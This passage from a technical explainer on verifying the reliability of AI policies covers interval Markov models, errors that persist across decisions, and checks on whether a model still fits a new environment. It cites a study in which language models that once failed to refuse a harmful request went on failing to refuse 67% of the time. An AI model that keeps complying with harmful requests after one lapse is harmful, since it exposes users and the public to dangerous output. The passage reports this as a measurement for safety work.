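| Uniform noise, ε = 0.05 | 0.096 | 0.000008 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.05 | 0.401 | 0.001 |
| Range from 0 to 0.095 | 0.63 | 0.006 |

Contamination and the range both include an adversary, but neither reaches 0.030 because the adversary can raise the probability of the wrong action to at most 0.05 or 0.095 at any decision, however many wrong actions came before. A Markov chain with one abstract state, fitted to unlimited data, would give 0.0002.

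Persistence has the opposite effect for the original property, where one wrong action is enough to violate it. It concentrates the errors in a few runs and lowers the true risk from 0.263 to 0.030, so assuming independence overestimates the risk.

The error rate at each decision doesn't determine the probability of at least one error or of three in a row. If the policy errs with probability 0.03 at each of ten decisions, the probability of at least one error can be anywhere from 0.03, if all the errors occur in the same runs, to 0.30, if no run contains more than one. The probability of three in a row can be anywhere from 0 to 0.09. It can't exceed 0.09 because any three consecutive decisions include decision 3, 6 or 9, and the policy errs at each of those with probability 0.03. It equals 0.09 if 3% of runs have errors at all of decisions 1 to 3, a different 3% at all of 4 to 6, and another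 3% at all of 7 to 9.

### A limit that holds after every history

An interval model with an adversary that can choose again at every visit contains the true policy's behaviour exactly when

l(s, a) ≤ P(a | h) ≤ u(s, a) for every possible history h that ends in state s

Here h is the sequence of states and actions that the model records, and l and u are the limits on the probability of action a. If the condition holds, the adversary can pick the policy's true probabilities after each history and so reproduce its behaviour exactly. If it fails after some history, the policy's behaviour there falls outside the model, and the bound may be wrong for properties that depend on that behaviour. For contamination, the policy's probabilities after every history must be a mixture that gives the surrogate a weight of at least 1 − ε.

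The policy with persistent errors meets the limit of 0.095 at the first decision, where its error probability is 0.03. But after one wrong action, the probability of another is 1. Less persistent errors can also cause problems. In the earlier fog example, the policy errs with probability 0.3 per decision in one run out of ten. Its average error rate is again 0.03, but the probability that it fails by making three errors in a row is 0.016, well above the 0.006 obtained from the range.

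If the sets of allowed probabilities are separate for each state, verification may be able to cover policies with memory without widening the bounds. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) cites a result by Krak and coauthors about the probability of ever reaching a set of states. Under this condition, the highest and lowest values over ordinary Markov chains also bound that probability for every history-dependent process that stays within the allowed sets.

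Test data usually provide only averages over the histories the test happened to include. Persistent errors can also make the confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose the engineer records 30 complete runs of the policy with persistent errors. With probability 0.40, none of them is bad. In that case, treating the 300 correct decisions as independent gives an upper limit of 0.0099 on the error rate per decision, below the true 0.03, and a bound of less than one in 100,000 on the probability of three errors in a row.

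A policy with memory, such as a language-model agent that keeps its conversation history, breaks the condition whenever its memory affects its errors and the model leaves that memory out. Marzari and colleagues list such policies among the main open problems in the field, because most existing methods treat each decision separately. A policy without memory can also make persistent errors, because fog, a dirty lens or a failing web service can last for many decisions. If the model doesn't record such a problem, past errors are evidence that it is still present.

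### How strongly real errors depend on each other

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (*Old Habits Die Hard*, 2026) measured how often a language model repeats its previous behaviour in conversations of 20 turns. On one set of harmful requests, three open models failed to refuse, on average, 10% of the time after a refusal and 67% of the time after a failure to refuse. In a Markov chain with these rates, the model fails to refuse in 23% of turns overall. The probability of three failures in a row within ten turns is 0.33, compared with 0.08 if failures were independent and occurred at the same 23% rate.

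Part of this dependence arises because Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other. When they held the question fixed for one model and varied only what came before it, the previous behaviour still shifted the rates by 3 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Both causes matter to a verifier, since similar requests often follow each other in real use too. The effect was smaller for factual errors than for refusals. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, tested only on factual questions and on agreeing with the user, showed shifts of −1 to 40 points.

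Researchers can separate the effect of past mistakes from the difficulty of the task by writing errors into the history. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to look up numbers and keep a running total, and replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but mistakes in the history still affected them. The mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

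In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, number 400 records one at a time. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the chance of a first counting error was 0.007 per step, but 63% of all lines had the wrong number because the model rarely recovered. A single error rate can't describe both figures. In another test, Serval changed one number in the model's history by ten, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs.

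A third kind of evidence comes from fitting a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved mode determines the chance of success and changes at random between tasks. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) fitted one to long sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered reading-comprehension questions. The three fitted modes had success rates of 0.95, 0.66 and 0.16, and the worst lasted 16 tasks on average. Under this model, the probability that the next three answers are all wrong is 0.53 if the session is in the worst mode and 0.0008 if it is in the best.

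The evidence that these modes are real is weak, though. The three-mode model predicted held-out answers only slightly better than a model with independent errors. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues' estimate was just as uncertain after they shuffled the answers into random order, which should destroy any dependence between tasks, yet they present its wider uncertainty as a sign of such dependence. For Claude's coding sessions, the comparison favoured the model with independent errors.

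Driving systems are designed so that a failure takes several errors in a row. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a system whose tracker drops a stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive images, and five further misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed the car in one image in ten, independently each time, the chance of 14 misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if it always misses one kind of vehicle, and one stopped car in a thousand is of that kind, the chance is at least 0.001, although the average miss rate hardly changes.

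Detector failures depend on each other over time. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a detector's internal signals to predict failures up to 1.5 seconds ahead, only modestly less well than it recognises current ones. This prediction would be impossible if failures were unrelated to earlier images. The study did not track which object the detector missed, so it doesn't give the probability of missing the same car 14 times.

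### Allowing for persistent errors

Several changes to the model can account for persistence. The table shows each one applied to the policy with persistent errors, whose true probability of three wrong actions in a row is 0.030. Methods that need an error rate use 0.03.

| Method | Failure probability or bound |
|---|---|
| Record the last action and fit one probability to each case | 0.024 |
| Record the last action and the number of the decision | 0.030 |
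| Add a hidden mode with probability at most 0.03 | 0.030 |
| Use only the average error rate at each decision | 0.09 |
| Let an adversary take over after the first wrong action | 0.216 |
| Test 300 whole runs, of which nine fail | 0.052 |

The most direct method is to add history to the state. A model that records the last action can give a second wrong action a probability of 1. It still gives the first wrong action a probability of only 0.024, because it averages the first decision, when bad runs go wrong, with later decisions in good runs, where the risk is zero. Recording more history also quickly increases the number of states. With five actions, recording the last three multiplies the number of states by 125, and each state needs its own data. A long history may be necessary, since Simhi and colleagues found that behaviour two and three turns earlier still had some effect.

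Engineers can test whether a short history is enough. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to recorded runs of AI agents and checks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the current state alone, after a penalty for the extra parameters. The tests worked well on simulated data, but passing one doesn't prove that the every-history condition holds, because rare persistent errors may not appear in the recorded runs.

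A hidden mode is more economical when the engineer knows what causes the persistence. If a run is in a faulty mode with probability m throughout, then

P(failure) = m · P(failure in the faulty mode) + (1 − m) · P(failure in the normal mode)

The worst case is at one end of the range for m. If the engineer knows only that 30 test runs showed no fault, m could be as high as 0.095, and so could the failure probability. If the engineer knows nothing about m, the worst case is the worse of the two modes. The method also requires the failure probability within each mode, and it leaves out any mode that nobody thought of. For modes that change during a run, *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) offers some support for using a simple model. In most runs of the reasoning models it studied, a chain that used only the current mode described the changes better than one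 that also used the previous mode.

When every probability is fixed, hiding the mode does not change the calculation, because the model checker can treat the mode as part of the state. Hiding the mode matters when the model still contains an adversary, because restricting the adversary to what the policy can observe requires a partially observable model, which has the computational difficulties described earlier.

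The engineer needs to know less if the model lets an adversary choose every action after the first wrong one. The model then needs only a limit u on the chance of a wrong action given a history that contains none so far. The adversary can complete a sequence of three wrong actions if the first comes by decision 8, so the bound is 1 − (1 − u)^8, or 0.216 for u = 0.03. This covers any kind of persistence that begins with an error, but it ignores recovery, so the bound approaches 1 on long runs. If persistence begins without a visible error, as with fog, the bound covers it only if u allows for it.

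The bound of 0.09 from average rates needs no condition on histories, but it relies on an argument specific to this property.

Testing whole runs can bound the probability that a run fails, even if decisions within a run depend on each other. If nine of 300 runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on that probability is 0.052 at 95% confidence. The runs must still be independent of each other, which 300 runs on the same foggy day are not. The result covers only the tested property and horizon. Showing that a failure probability is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

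Engineers can also change the system so that it fits the model better. Gross and colleagues verified language models that received a fresh prompt for every state, and an agent deployed in the same way can't copy its earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors, but the agent then also loses useful information. Serval instead kept the history and added a reminder of the correct count before each message, which corrected the altered number within two steps in all 20 runs. But the reminder came from a program that always had the right count, and few real tasks have such a program. None of these changes reduces errors caused by fog.

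If a network has built-in memory, the verifier can in principle treat that memory as part of the state. Marzari and colleagues explain that it is hard to work out which memory contents real histories can produce. The usual approximations include memory contents that can never occur, which can make the bound too pessimistic to use.

### Checking the model in a new environment

A new environment can change the policy's error rates in every run, so that even ranges that once held after every history no longer do. Peper and colleagues developed a way to estimate whether an interval MDP built in one environment still fits another. The engineer collects new data and processes each abstract state, or tile, as follows:

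1. Start with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible set of probabilities for the network's estimates. The starting version treats all sets as equally likely.
2. Update it by adding the number of times each estimate occurred in the new environment.
3. Draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and count the share that lie entirely within the old ranges.

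That share is the estimated chance that the tile's old ranges still hold. Suppose that, in the ten-decision example, the old range for the fatal action is 0.02 to 0.04, and the engineer considers only whether each action is fatal. If 9 of 300 new decisions are fatal, the chance that the new rate lies in the range is 0.68. If 18 of 300 are fatal, the chance falls to 0.04. If 90 of 3,000 are fatal, which is the same rate as 9 of 300, the chance is above 0.99, so a low figure can result from having too few new data.

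If the chance that the whole model still fits is at least 1 − γ, and the model guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − β, then

P over possible new environments [ P over runs (the system is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

This has the same nested form as the earlier guarantee at 95% confidence, but the outer probability is a Bayesian degree of belief that depends on the starting distribution, not a success rate over repeated experiments.

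Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that must come within two units of a target whose position it estimates with noise. From ten starting points, the model guaranteed success with probabilities of 0.69 to 0.84. They then recorded 1,000 runs in each of 14 settings:

| Setting | Actual success rate | Estimated chance that the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Four data sets from the original environment | 1.000 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
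| Ten environments with estimates shifted by 2.45 to 3.00 units | 0.025 to 0.505 | 0.0000 |

The separation is perfect, but all the shifts were larger than the two-unit radius that counted as success. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, for which an engineer would most need the method, because they could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the model.

The second case study was the hill-climbing car described earlier. Its new data came from 50 runs with the same level of image noise as before, so this study did not test a changed environment. In both studies, demanding more confidence in the original ranges made them wider, which raised the chance that new data would fit but lowered the guaranteed probability of success.

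The figures of 0.65 to 0.78 are medians over the tiles, so half the tiles have a lower chance of fitting. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little new data made the minimum very low. But they state their theorem only for the most conservative version of the method, so the reported medians have no formal guarantee.

Even the minimum overstates the chance that matters for the theorem, which is the chance that the old ranges hold in all tiles at once. The method updates each tile separately, so this chance is the product of the individual chances. For 100 tiles at 0.99 each, it is only 0.37. The target-reaching model has 576 tiles, so each would need a chance of about 0.9999 for the overall chance to be 0.95.

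If the error rates are unlikely to fit within the old ranges, the old guarantee no longer applies. The system may still be safe, because a better camera could also move the error rates outside those ranges. With enough new data, an engineer can build a new interval model.

Errors can also persist within a run despite a high chance of fitting. The method compares average rates in each tile, and its model redraws the random conditions at every step. An environment where the camera fails throughout 3% of runs could therefore pass the check if its average error rates stayed within the old ranges.
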